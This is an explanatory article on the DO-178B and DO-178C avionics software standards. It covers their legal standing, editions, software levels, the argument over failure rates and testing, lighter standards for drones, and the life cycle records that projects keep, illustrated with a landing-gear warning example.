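# DO-178B and evidence across the software life cycle in avionics regulation

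## The standard, its legal standing and its basic terms

DO-178B, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), is the guidance that aviation authorities came to use to judge the software in civil aircraft. It was published by RTCA, an American standards body, and by its European counterpart, EUROCAE, as ED-12B. A company that follows DO-178B has to plan in writing how it will build and check the software. It then states what the software has to do, links each of these requirements to the corresponding design, code and tests, runs the tests, and measures how much of the code they exercised. It keeps records of all this for a government authority to inspect. The amount of work depends on how much harm a software failure could do, ranging from a great deal if it could bring the aircraft down to almost none if it would not affect the flight. DO-178C, the 2011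 edition, keeps this scheme and its main terms, so what follows applies to both editions unless one is named.

For each stage of the work, RTCA's guidance gives objectives, which are results the company has to show; activities, which are ways of reaching those results; and descriptions of the evidence, called life cycle data. For example, one objective is that the code complies with the detailed requirements. The usual activity is a review in which an engineer compares the two, and the evidence is the record of that review.

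### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a cockpit computer has to warn the pilots when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is not down. The code below is in Ada, a programming language common in avionics.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A statement of what the software has to produce, given its inputs and constraints | "Turn on the gear warning below 800 feet if the gear is not locked down or its sensor has failed." |
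| Source code | The text that programmers write | `Warn := Alt < 800 and (not Locked or Failed);` |
| Compiler | A program that translates source code into object code | An Ada compiler reads the line above and produces instructions for the cockpit computer's processor. |
| Object code | The low-level form of the program, made of machine instructions | Load the altitude, compare it with 800, and skip the rest if it is not lower. |
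| Verification | Checking the result of a step against what went into that step | Set the altitude to 500 and the gear to unlocked, run the program, and see whether the warning comes on. |

Requirements can be high-level or low-level, and the one in the table is high-level. A low-level requirement would also specify which altitude the computer uses, its units and how often the computer reads it, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Object code, as the DO-178B glossary defines it, is still missing some memory addresses. A program called the linker fills these in and joins the pieces into executable object code, which is installed in the aircraft.

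Verification compares the software with its requirements, so every check in the table can pass even if 800 feet is the wrong height for the warning. Deciding whether the requirements are right and complete is called validation, and the 1992 committee left that to the engineers responsible for the whole system.

The glossary distinguishes between errors, faults and failures. A programmer who types 80 instead of 800 makes an error. The resulting wrong comparison in the program is a fault. If the landing gear warning then stays silent at 500 feet with the gear up, that is a failure. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure, which is a large part of why nobody accepts a record of trouble-free running as sufficient proof by itself.

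### How an aircraft gets its approval

Certification is legal recognition that a product complies with the requirements that apply to it. The applicant is the company seeking certification, which may make a whole aircraft or a single piece of equipment inside one. The certification authority is the government body that grants certification, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. An applicant earns certification credit for a piece of work when the authority accepts that the work satisfies a requirement.

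An applicant can ask for approval of a complete design (a type certificate), of a change to an existing design (a supplemental type certificate), or of a piece of equipment built to a published minimum standard (in the United States, a technical standard order authorization). In its first circular on DO-178, the FAA listed the relevant parts of the federal regulations: Part 21 on certification procedures, Parts 23 and 25 on aeroplanes, Parts 27 and 29 on helicopters, and Part 33 on engines. These rules cover aircraft, engines and their systems. Broadly, a system must perform its intended function, and the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely that failure must be. The rules contain little about software and almost nothing on what counts as adequate proof for it.

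The FAA fills this gap with an advisory circular on software, AC 20-115, in which it tells applicants what it will accept. In the original version, the agency offered DO-178 as "a means, but not the only means" of securing approval. The current version, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which is numbered AC 20-115D, uses nearly the same wording, describing an *acceptable* means but not the only one. The agency adds that the circular is neither mandatory nor a regulation.

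DO-178B itself is not legally binding. RTCA stated in the foreword that it is not an agency of the United States government and that its findings are recommendations. RTCA's president, Carol Huegel, later noted that the organisation once served as a federal advisory committee but is now an independent standards organisation, with no duty to answer recommendations from the US accident investigators (RTCA, *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary*, 2026).

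An RTCA committee led by Roger Seeman of Boeing and a EUROCAE group led by Daniel Hawkes of the British Civil Aviation Authority wrote DO-178B together by consensus, and the page after the foreword gives a dictionary definition of "consensus". The committee avoided the words "shall" and "must" because the guidelines have no force of law and an applicant may have other methods.

### How voluntary guidance binds in practice

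The FAA writes that an applicant who chooses the route in AC 20-115D "must follow it in all applicable respects". For DO-178C, that means satisfying every objective for the software's level and producing all the life cycle data that go with those objectives. The level is a grade from A to E that reflects how serious a failure would be.

EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the circular, allows an applicant to use an alternative to DO-178C if it meets the relevant requirements and ensures an equivalent level of software safety. EASA also has to approve the alternative for each product or article. The company therefore has to work out what DO-178C would have achieved, argue that its own method achieves as much, and expect to argue it again for the next product. Few companies have a reason to do this when everyone involved is familiar with the accepted route. As early as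 1992, the committee recorded that manufacturers and certification authorities throughout the world were using the previous edition as their primary source of guidelines on software.

There has been some effort to make it easier for applicants to use other standards. A report on the FAA website describes joint work on a set of criteria for assessing them, which the participants call an Abstraction Layer. In June 2021 the group recommended a trial on ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, and a framework for recognising, in avionics projects, standards that pass the assessment. Two industry associations endorsed the plan that December. The work was still at the stage of trials and frameworks almost forty years after the first circular, which suggests that applicants had made little use of the words "not the only means".

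### Four editions

RTCA set up its first committee on avionics software in May 1980. EUROCAE, which had its own group, had a text ready to publish by October of that year but held it back so that the two bodies could write one set of guidelines. RTCA's history dates the result, DO-178, to January 1982, but the FAA's first circular gives November 1981.

| Edition | Published | European twin | FAA circular | Names of the levels |
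|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | 1982 | ED-12 | AC 20-115 (1982) | Critical, Essential, Non-Essential |
| DO-178A | 1985 | ED-12A | AC 20-115A (1986) | 1, 2, 3 |
| DO-178B | December 1992 | ED-12B | AC 20-115B (1993) | A to E |
| DO-178C | December 2011 | ED-12C | AC 20-115C (2013), AC 20-115D (2017) | A to E |

DO-178B was a complete rewrite of DO-178A. The FAA had asked for a revision in 1989 because software technology had changed in ways the 1985 committee had not foreseen, and because people were interpreting some crucial passages differently. The new committee was told to make the criteria suitable for demonstrating compliance objectively. It therefore organised the whole document around processes, each with its own objectives, with tables showing which objectives apply at each software level and which require an independent check. It also replaced the three levels with five. It let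 projects go through the stages of development in different orders, as long as their plans set the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Verification relies mainly on tests written from the requirements, supplemented by measuring which code the tests exercise. A new section covers topics DO-178A had not, including the reuse of older software, the qualification of software tools, and alternative methods such as mathematical proof.

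The FAA's *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautic, Inc. Document RTCA/DO-178B* (1993), issued as AC 20-115B, recognised the new edition on 11 January 1993, six weeks after RTCA approved it. EASA's equivalent was AMC 20-115B, which is listed in the references of EASA's *Terms of Reference* (2012) for the next update.

The change from DO-178B to DO-178C was much smaller. RTCA and EUROCAE launched the committee for the revision in December 2004. The committee thought DO-178B balanced effort and confidence well, so it set out to clarify the text without making compliance harder. The core document kept its structure and its levels. One addition was the "parameter data item", a set of configuration values that the software reads and that a company can edit without changing the code.

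Most of the new material went into separate volumes. Three of them are supplements for particular techniques: DO-331 for model-based development, in which engineers build the software from a formal diagram or model; DO-332 for object-oriented programming; and DO-333 for formal methods, meaning mathematical reasoning about what a program can do. According to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, they add, modify or delete content in the core document for the technology in question. The supplements are used with DO-178C, so an applicant who uses both a model and a proof applies DO-178C and two supplements, and has to explain in its plan which objectives from each volume apply to which part of the software. DO-330, on tools, has its own complete set of objectives. DO-248C collects frequently asked questions and discussion papers.

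### Where things stand at the end of 2026

DO-178C is the edition that the FAA and EASA recognise, and the FAA lists AC 20-115D as active. The agency cancelled its circular on DO-178B in July 2013, but DO-178B did not go out of use with it. Under both the American and the European circular, a company with established DO-178B processes may go on using them for new software if it meets six conditions:

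- The processes have no known deficiencies, such as an unresolved audit finding.
- The company has already used them for software in a certified product, at a level at least as high as the new software needs.
- If the project involves models, object-oriented programming or formal methods, the authority has already accepted the company's way of handling them on an earlier project.
- The same goes for configuration data, although a company without an accepted process may set up a new one under DO-178C.
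- Neither the processes nor the development environment has changed significantly.
- The company does not intend to declare that the software satisfies DO-178C.

A company that fails any of these conditions is to upgrade to DO-178C, and a company setting up its processes for the first time is to start there. As a result, DO-178B remains in use at firms that have a good record with it and change very little. A firm that has certified only Level B software under DO-178B cannot rely on this permission to certify Level A software.

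Software approved under an earlier edition can be used in a new installation on its original approval if its service history is sound, its level is high enough for that installation and nobody has modified it. The two authorities provide a conversion from the old levels to the new, under which DO-178A Level 2 software can count for Levels B, C and D but not A.

A joint committee, RTCA's SC-240 and EUROCAE's WG-117, is working on the next round of revisions. EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards* lists drafts of new versions of the volume on tools and the supporting information, both with a target of June 2029, and of the supplement on model-based development, with a target of June 2030. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) lists the American versions of the same three documents, DO-330, DO-248C and DO-331. Neither list includes the core text, DO-178C. The June 2024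 version of the committee's brief, RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024), treats DO-178C as a fixed reference and says that nothing new should force changes on development work that is finished or in progress. DO-178C will probably be close to twenty years old before anyone replaces it.

A different group is writing a separate document for small drones and other lower-risk aircraft instead of adapting DO-178C. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in July 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-356*, 2026).

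The FAA has not yet issued AC 20-115E, the successor to AC 20-115D. In December 2025 the agency described the revision only as "potential" and tied it to DO-395, a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software (FAA, 2025). Six months later it gave the revision its number, though DO-395 was still unfinished (FAA, 2026). In late November 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* listed three drafts, and AC 20-115E was not among them.

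DO-395 is the most contentious item in the programme because off-the-shelf and open-source software seldom comes with the records that DO-178C calls for. The committee split the work into two releases, the first for Levels C and D and the second for Levels A and B. When an RTCA member asked in December 2025 what the regulators thought of the second release, Brenda Ocker of the FAA replied that the agency wanted to see the final product and how industry used it before deciding on Levels A and B.

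## Software levels and why they carry no failure rate

Levels A and B, for which the FAA is holding back on open-source software, cover software whose failure could kill or seriously injure people. To assign a level, engineers start with a system safety assessment of the aircraft. They list the ways each function could fail and judge how bad the result, called a failure condition, would be for the aircraft and everyone in it. In DO-178B, RTCA took five categories of failure condition from the authorities' guidance on system safety and paired each with a software level.

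| Failure condition | Effect | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | A |
| Hazardous/severe-major | Safety margins shrink greatly, the crew are too overloaded or distressed to do their tasks reliably, or a few occupants suffer serious or fatal injuries | B |
| Major | Safety margins shrink significantly, the crew's workload rises significantly, or occupants suffer discomfort and possibly injuries | C |
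| Minor | Safety margins shrink slightly, and the crew can easily cope, for example by making a routine change of flight plan | D |
| No effect | The aircraft can do everything it could before, and the crew have no extra work | E |

Software is Level A if its misbehaviour would cause or contribute to a catastrophic condition, even if other things also go wrong. The definitions of Levels B to D follow the same pattern. Once the certification authority confirms that software is Level E, DO-178B requires nothing more of the applicant. Many engineers call the software level a "design assurance level", or DAL.

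DO-178C keeps the five categories. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, warns them to treat the list of categories as a summary and to look up the definitions in the safety guidance.

### How a level is assigned

The assessors first ask what would happen if a function stopped working or did the wrong thing, regardless of how the system will be built. For example, if the landing gear warning stays silent, the crew may land with the wheels up. If it sounds when the gear is down and locked, it distracts them at a busy moment. The assessors rate both outcomes, and the more severe rating sets the software level. The same rule applies when one piece of software contributes to several failure conditions.

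The software level depends on a judgement that assessors make before the software team starts work. If they underrate the severity of a malfunction, as Boeing's assessors did with the new trim function on the 737 MAX, the team can satisfy every objective for the assigned level and still produce too little evidence.

In DO-178B, RTCA advises that an applicant who expects to add functions later may want to start at a higher software level than the first version needs, because the missing life cycle data is difficult to produce afterwards. Some equipment, such as the accident recorder that operating rules require, has no bearing on whether the aircraft can fly safely. For such equipment, RTCA advises a software level that suits the equipment's purpose. The minimum standard for the equipment sometimes specifies that level.

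### How design can lower a level

The initial software level can be lowered once the designers have decided how to build the system. If a fault in any one of several software components could cause the failure condition, which DO-178B calls a serial implementation, all of them take the level of the worst condition. In a parallel implementation, more than one component has to misbehave to cause the condition. At least one component then keeps the level of the worst condition, and the others take the level assigned to loss of the function.

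Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown, which cuts the wing's lift and puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Suppose the assessors rate spoilers that rise just before landing as catastrophic, and spoilers that fail to rise after landing as major, because the aircraft then needs more runway. A single program that commands the spoilers could cause either failure, so it is Level A, the level for the more severe one.

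Now the designers add a monitor, a small separate computer with its own sensors on the landing gear. It cuts hydraulic power to the panels whenever the aircraft is in the air, so they do not move if the control program wrongly commands the spoilers to rise in flight. The worst the control program can now do by itself is leave the crew without spoilers on the runway, which is a major failure condition, so it drops to Level C. The monitor takes over Level A. The most demanding work now applies to a small program that only has to determine whether the aircraft is in the air, rather than to a large one that may have to deal with braking, speed, rejected take-offs and several pilot settings.

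RTCA attaches three conditions to this reduction:

- The monitor's software takes the level of the worst failure condition of the function it watches.
- The monitor has to detect the faults it is there to detect, under all the necessary conditions.
- The failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor.

The third condition is easy to break by accident. If the control program and the monitor shared one wheel sensor, and it stuck at "on the ground", the program would raise the spoilers in flight and the monitor would not stop it, even though both programs met their requirements. A monitor can also trip when nothing is wrong, and the assessors have to count that as one of the ways of losing the spoilers.

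Partitioning is another way to keep a level down. It isolates software components so that a fault in one cannot spread to another, which allows each component's level to be based on the effects of its own failures. This matters more than it did in 1992, because many functions now share a computer. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, contrasts this with older aircraft, in which a faulty autopilot might pass wrong values to the flight management system but left that system's own computer working. On a shared computer, the applicant has to show that components cannot interfere with one another through the processor, memory, timers, interrupts or shared data. The software that enforces the partition takes the highest level of any component it separates. If the spoiler program and its monitor ran on one machine, the partitioning software would have to be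 Level A. The FAA notes that DO-178C extends partitioning to components running on different hardware.

The third technique is to have separate teams write two or more versions of the same function and compare their outputs. RTCA is cautious about these dissimilar versions. Nobody can usually measure how different they are, and a mistake in the shared requirements will appear in every version. A brief disagreement between outputs can also shut down a healthy function. RTCA therefore describes dissimilar versions mainly as extra protection, for use after the applicant has met the normal verification objectives. It does allow some reduction in verification if the assessors accept the resulting risk of losing the function.

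According to the FAA, DO-178C repeats the passages on monitoring and dissimilar versions unchanged. It drops the paragraph on parallel implementations and adds a note that its guidance on the independence of dissimilar versions is not meant to justify a lower software level.

### How much each level asks for

| Software level | Objectives in DO-178B | With independence | Objectives in DO-178C | With independence |
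|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 25 | 71 | 30 |
| B | 65 | 14 | 69 | 18 |
| C | 57 | 2 | 62 | 5 |
| D | 28 | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rushby gives the same totals for DO-178B. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, gives the same totals for Levels A to C of DO-178C. Sources disagree more on how many objectives need independence, meaning a check by someone other than the author. The table shows the usual figures for DO-178C, but Rapita Systems gives 33, 21 and 8 for Levels A, B and C.

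Some of the increase in objectives between the editions comes from splitting existing ones. The FAA says the committee split up the quality assurance objectives to make them clearer. Other objectives are new to the tables, including some on configuration data and one on object code that does not trace to source code.

Levels A and B differ by only one or two objectives, but Level A requires a second person for many more of the checks. The largest drop is between Levels C and D, where more than half of the objectives disappear, including almost all checking of source code and the detailed reviews of the design. A Level D program still needs high-level requirements and tests against them.

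### Where the numbers belong

Aviation authorities do set numerical probability limits for failure conditions. American and European rules for large aeroplanes require a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", which in the guidance means a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The figures for hazardous and major conditions are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

Rushby gives two explanations for the first figure. In one, 100 aircraft of the same type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other starts from the record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them due to system failures.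 Dividing the rate of accidents due to system failures, about 10⁻⁷ per hour, among a hundred conditions gives 10⁻⁹ again.

RTCA states in DO-178B that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", and that the safety assessment cannot use software levels in the way it uses hardware failure rates. Some sources still associate failure rates with the levels. Rapita Systems prints 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ beside Levels A, B and C. *Beyond Tradition* (2023), a paper on using agile methods with DO-178C, lists the component's failure rate among the things that define a level.

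Software levels carry no failure rate because software does not wear out as hardware does. Pumps wear out at different times, so an engineer can run a thousand of them and measure a rate. A program with a fault fails whenever the conditions that trigger the fault arise, and every copy on every aircraft fails in the same way. Adding a second identical computer protects against a burnt-out chip but not against the software fault. The 1992 committee examined methods for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification and concluded that none gave results it could trust for this purpose.

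The sentence about failure rates appears only in DO-178B. The FAA lists it among the four paragraphs that the committee cut from the passage on assigning levels in DO-178C. DO-178C still takes the same position, however. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes its warning that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error "in the same way as for random hardware failures".

The authorities tolerate each failure condition up to a certain rate, but the objectives for the matching software level are all about whether the program is correct, and higher levels have more of them. This does not explain why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour, a gap that Rushby calls a conundrum.

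### Why testing cannot supply the number

One way to establish a failure rate for software would be to run it long enough to measure one. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below r, a tester must run the program without failure for long enough that a program with rate r would have had at most a 1% chance of running that long without failing. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.01 gives t = ln(100)/r, or about 4.6/r hours.

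| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

A thousand machines would still need 525 years to complete the hours in the last row. A single failure raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours. If the engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program and strictly have to start again. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those the software will meet in flight, including the rare ones.

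Two papers published in 1993 made this argument standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated the testing times and showed that two ways of shortening them would not work. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix faults would still need far too much testing. Combining several dissimilar versions and multiplying their failure rates together works only if the versions fail independently, and testers could not confirm that at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

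In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if an assessor knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. They accepted that evidence from different sources could be combined, but thought the gain too small to reach 10⁻⁹.

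Service history has the same shortage of hours. Applicants can offer it as evidence under both editions, and DO-178C has more detailed headings on whether the history is relevant and long enough, and on how the company recorded problems. The fleet in Rushby's first calculation flies 10 million hours in its whole life, about 460 times too few. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports over 22,000 certified jets in service worldwide. If all of them carried one identical program and flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take about 70 years to reach the required total.

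### The reply from prior evidence

Testing looks hopeless partly because the calculation ignores how the software was made. The reply to the 1993 papers is to include that evidence as a prior probability that the program contains no fault that could ever cause a failure.

Suppose the assessors have good reason to put the probability that a program has no faults at nine in ten, and the program then runs for some period without failing. If it has no faults, it will never fail. If it has a fault, it had some chance x of surviving that period. The chance that it survives a second period of the same length is (0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x), which is at least about 97% for any value of x. An assessor with no prior knowledge would give it an even chance of surviving the second period.

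Rushby uses the same idea to answer his conundrum, building on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. He calls software "perfect" if it will never suffer a safety failure. A correct program may still be imperfect, because the requirements it satisfies may be wrong. Nobody can be sure that Level A software is perfect, but an assessor may think it more likely to be perfect than Level B software, so more evidence of correctness is relevant to the probability of failure. The probability that the software fails is at most the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by the probability that it fails if it is imperfect.

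In Rushby's account, different industries focus on different factors in this product. Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume the software is imperfect and ask for enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they depend entirely on a low probability that the software is imperfect. If Level A software is to fail less than once in a billion hours, the process must keep that probability below one in a billion.

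He doubts that it does. Software has been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several incidents, in programs with far fewer than a billion hours of operation, so he puts the overall rate at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft makers also test whole systems heavily, for which DO-178B gives no credit, and he supposes that this testing alone keeps the failure probability of imperfect software below one in a thousand. The chance of imperfection at Level A could then be as high as one in ten thousand. He presents these as rough estimates, but they are among the few attempts to quantify what Level A achieves.

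The weak point of the reply is the starting probability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes two ways of finding it. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met all seven objectives for reviewing low-level requirements would ever fail because those requirements were flawed. The other is to count the systems in service that have never failed in that way. The paper plans to combine the answers into a figure for the whole of DO-178C, and it acknowledges that both methods have weaknesses.

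Daniels, who worked at the software verification company Verocel, found no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A or of any difference in defects between levels. The closest evidence he cites is a 2003 article by Andy German, who reported that static analysis, which examines code without running it, found no significant difference between Level A and Level B. That result is consistent with Level A having only one more objective than Level B. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would take an existing open-source program through Level D while another took it through C, B and A in turn, counting the defects found for the effort spent.

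Monitors can make a system's failure rate easier to calculate. Two complete programs may share faults, so nobody can safely multiply their failure rates. Rushby points to a result that instead allows the main system's failure rate to be multiplied by the probability that its monitor is imperfect. Suppose the spoiler program fails less than once in 100,000 hours, which fifty test rigs could show in about a year, and the monitor has a one in ten thousand chance of being imperfect. The combined failure rate is then below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A monitor can be simple enough for a mathematical proof to support the one in ten thousand figure, although that figure is still a judgement.

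### Whether the grading suits small aircraft and drones

The rules for small aeroplanes already loosen the link between failure conditions and software levels. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that a catastrophic condition leads to Level A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only Level C in many general aviation aircraft. The report supports loosening the link further. EUROCAE's working group on lower-risk applications, WG-127, complains that there is no level between C and D, so a company often has to do Level C work where something in between would fit the risk. DO-178C sets 62 objectives for Level C and 26 for Level D.

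The group also complains that drone makers and other newcomers, especially small firms with no background in certification, struggle to turn DO-178C's abstract objectives into engineering tasks. It adds that neither the current documents nor other working groups deal directly with off-the-shelf software, artificial intelligence and other newer techniques in low-risk uses.

Some engineers have already made their own intermediate process. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes a custom subset of objectives, chosen by how much each matters at the lower levels and how far tools can automate it. The process still includes writing high-level requirements and testing the finished program against them. It gives less importance to the objectives for checking code, because these do not apply at Level D.

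The case against a lighter standard is that nobody knows which objectives are effective. Daniels warns that people who cut objectives to save money could "stop doing something that really matters". WG-127 cannot rule this out for the objectives that Level C requires and Level D does not, since the defect data do not exist. But the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to defend all 62 objectives with confidence. Heavy requirements could also make flying less safe if they keep useful software out of small aircraft. Rushby credits software-based terrain warnings with the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety.

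Regulators also have the opposite worry, that complex technology is finding its way into "lower-level" aircraft that are exempt from development assurance altogether, according to *WK98413*, a proposal that the American standards body ASTM opened in March 2026. Even a lighter standard would add work for those aircraft.

EUROCAE's council approved WG-127 in April 2023, according to *Call for Participation WG-127* (2023), and the group published its rationale in March 2024. The comment period for its draft, ED-356, *Software Development Assurance for Lower-risk Aviation Applications*, closed on 24 August 2026. The draft sets out the minimum development processes and the limits of verification for systems in EASA's "specific" category of drone operations, and lets developers choose their methods. The specific category lies between the "open" category, which needs no software standard, and the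 "certified" category, which follows DO-178C. EUROCAE also expects makers of equipment for light aeroplanes and small helicopters to use the document.

The group has been aligning its work with the Abstraction Layer criteria. Its page, EUROCAE's *Lower-risk Aviation Applications*, gave a target publication date of 30 September 2026. EUROCAE had not announced publication by early December, and drone makers in the specific category still had no software standard written for them.

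## The records a project must keep and who checks them

RTCA wrote each objective in DO-178B as a result and left most of the choice of method to the applicant. The tables at the back link each objective to an activity and a kind of evidence. For example, the row for the objective that the source code complies with the low-level requirements refers to the passage on code reviews. This objective applies at Levels A, B and C, and at Levels A and B someone other than the programmer has to do the check. The evidence is a record called Software Verification Results, and the table also shows how strictly the applicant has to control it. The tables in DO-178C have the same layout, with an extra column for the activities.

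An applicant can replace an activity with another one that reaches the same result, but cannot drop an applicable objective or its record.

### The processes

RTCA sorts the work into processes. In the planning process, the company decides how the project will run. The development processes produce the software, and they consist of writing requirements, designing, coding, and integration, in which engineers compile and link the code and load it into the computer that will fly. Four "integral" processes run alongside all of this until the end:

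- **Verification** checks the output of each step through reviews, analyses and tests.
- **Configuration management** keeps track of every version of every record, controls changes to them and makes sure that the company can retrieve them later.
- **Quality assurance** checks that people are following the plans and standards, whereas verification checks the software itself.
- **Certification liaison** keeps the applicant and the certification authority in agreement about what the applicant will show and how.

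Projects can do development work in different orders. RTCA gives the example of a single product with four components. The first goes through requirements, design, coding and integration in the usual sequence, the second reuses software from a certified aircraft, the third is simple enough to code directly from the software requirements, and the fourth starts as a prototype. A typical transition criterion, or condition for starting a process, is that a reviewer has finished checking the requirements before design begins. A team may start from incomplete inputs, but when the rest arrive it has to check that its earlier work is still valid.

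### An example: the gear warning

Suppose an aircraft maker wants a warning to sound if the aircraft is less than 800 feet above the ground and the landing gear is not locked, or if the crew presses a test switch. The safety assessors rate the warning's failure to sound on approach as catastrophic, so the software is Level A. A real assessment could well be milder, because pilots also have gear lights and a checklist, but this example uses Level A because every objective applies at that level.

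DO-178B describes twenty kinds of life cycle data. The company making the gear warning has to produce all of them.

### Plans and standards

The planning process produces eight of the twenty records. The most important is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC), in which the applicant tells the authority how it proposes to develop the software and show compliance, and asks it to agree. For the gear warning, the applicant would describe the system, explain why the software is Level A, outline the life cycle and the records, and point out anything unusual, such as a tool that replaces a manual check.

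The four other plans are mainly for the company's own staff. They cover development (including the programming language, compiler and other tools), verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The remaining three documents are the company's own standards for requirements, design and code. The code standard for the gear warning might limit how many conditions a programmer can combine in one decision.

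Level D projects do not need the three standards, according to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), an order that tells agency staff how to apply DO-178B. At the other levels, planning is complete once reviewers have checked the plans and standards and the company has put them under change control. RTCA allows other work to begin earlier if the plans and procedures for that work are ready.

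### From the system requirement to the code

The next four kinds of data make up the software and its specification. The Software Requirements Data contains the high-level requirements, and the Design Description contains the low-level requirements and the software architecture, meaning how the program divides into parts. The other two are the Source Code and the Executable Object Code. The table follows the gear warning through these records and the later ones. The labels are invented, but real projects use similar ones.

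| Record | Content for the gear warning |
|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-4 | The warning sounds when the aircraft is below 800 feet and the gear is not locked, or when the crew presses the test switch. |
| High-level requirement HLR-7 | Turn on the warning output if the height is below 800 feet and the gear-locked signal is off, or if the test signal is on. |
| Low-level requirement LLR-7.1 | Every 50 milliseconds, read the height in feet. Set `Low` to true if it is less than 800 and to false otherwise. |
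| Low-level requirement LLR-7.2 | In the same cycle, set `Warn` to true if `Low` is true and `Locked` is false, or if `Test` is true. Set it to false otherwise. |
| Source code, version 1 | `Warn := Low and (not Locked or Test);` |
| Test case TC-9 | Height 2,000 feet, gear locked, test switch pressed. Expected: warning on. |
| Test result, first run | Warning off. Fail. |
| Problem report PR-3 | The test switch has no effect above 800 feet. Cause: misplaced brackets in the source code. |
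| Source code, version 2 | `Warn := (Low and not Locked) or Test;` |
| Test result, second run | Warning on. Pass. |
| Software Configuration Index | Version 2 of the source file, the object code built from it, and the archive that holds both. |

The engineers responsible for the whole system own the system requirement, which is not one of the twenty kinds of data. They pass it to the software team along with the software level and any safety requirements.

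Traceability is the set of recorded links between these items. LLR-7.1 and LLR-7.2 link to HLR-7, which links to SYS-4. The source code links to the low-level requirements, and the test cases link to the requirements they test. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to code to find unimplemented requirements, and back from code to requirements to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover line that silences the warning above a certain speed.

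DO-178B requires this traceability but does not list the links as a separate kind of data. In DO-178C, the committee added Trace Data and a file for parameter data items, bringing the total to 22 kinds. The company could put the 800-foot threshold in such a file.

A trace link only records someone's judgement that two items correspond. Version 1 of the source code was linked to the right requirements, but the code was still wrong. A reviewer can use trace links to find the items to compare, but still has to compare them carefully.

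### Derived requirements

DO-178B defines derived requirements as those that arise during software development and may not trace directly to higher-level requirements. For example, an engineer designing the gear warning notices that the altimeter sometimes fails to send a valid height and that no requirement covers this. The engineer writes LLR-7.3: "If no valid height arrives, keep using the last valid one." DO-178C also counts as derived any requirement that specifies behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements.

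LLR-7.3 could cause the failure that the assessors rated catastrophic, although it looks harmless and would be easy to code and test. If the altimeter failed at 2,000 feet during the descent, the software would go on using 2,000 feet all the way to the runway. It would never set `Low` to true, so the warning would stay silent with the gear up, even though the software met all of its requirements.

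Both editions therefore require the software team to report derived requirements to the people doing the system safety assessment. Software engineers may not know which failures matter most on the aircraft, and the assessors did not know that someone would have to decide how to handle a missing height. Here the assessors might allow the software to keep the last height for one second, then require it to notify the crew that the warning is unavailable. That message is a new function, so the system engineers write a requirement for it, and the software team traces its work to that requirement.

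Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, show how requirements can leave out necessary details. As a case study, they wrote software that lets a drone detect other aircraft and steer away from them. They followed the Level B objectives of DO-178C but did not complete the integration phase. They wrote their high-level requirements in a formal language and used a tool to search for situations that violated them. The tool found a case in which the software identified a collision threat and did nothing about it. One requirement did not specify when to start an avoidance manoeuvre, and another did not specify which threat to deal with first. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements, each with a written reason.

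### Tests, results and problem reports

The company records its tests in the Software Verification Cases and Procedures. A case gives the inputs and the expected result, and a procedure gives the steps for running it. The test results go into the Software Verification Results, together with the records of reviews and analyses. At Level A, these results include a measure called MC/DC, which shows that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

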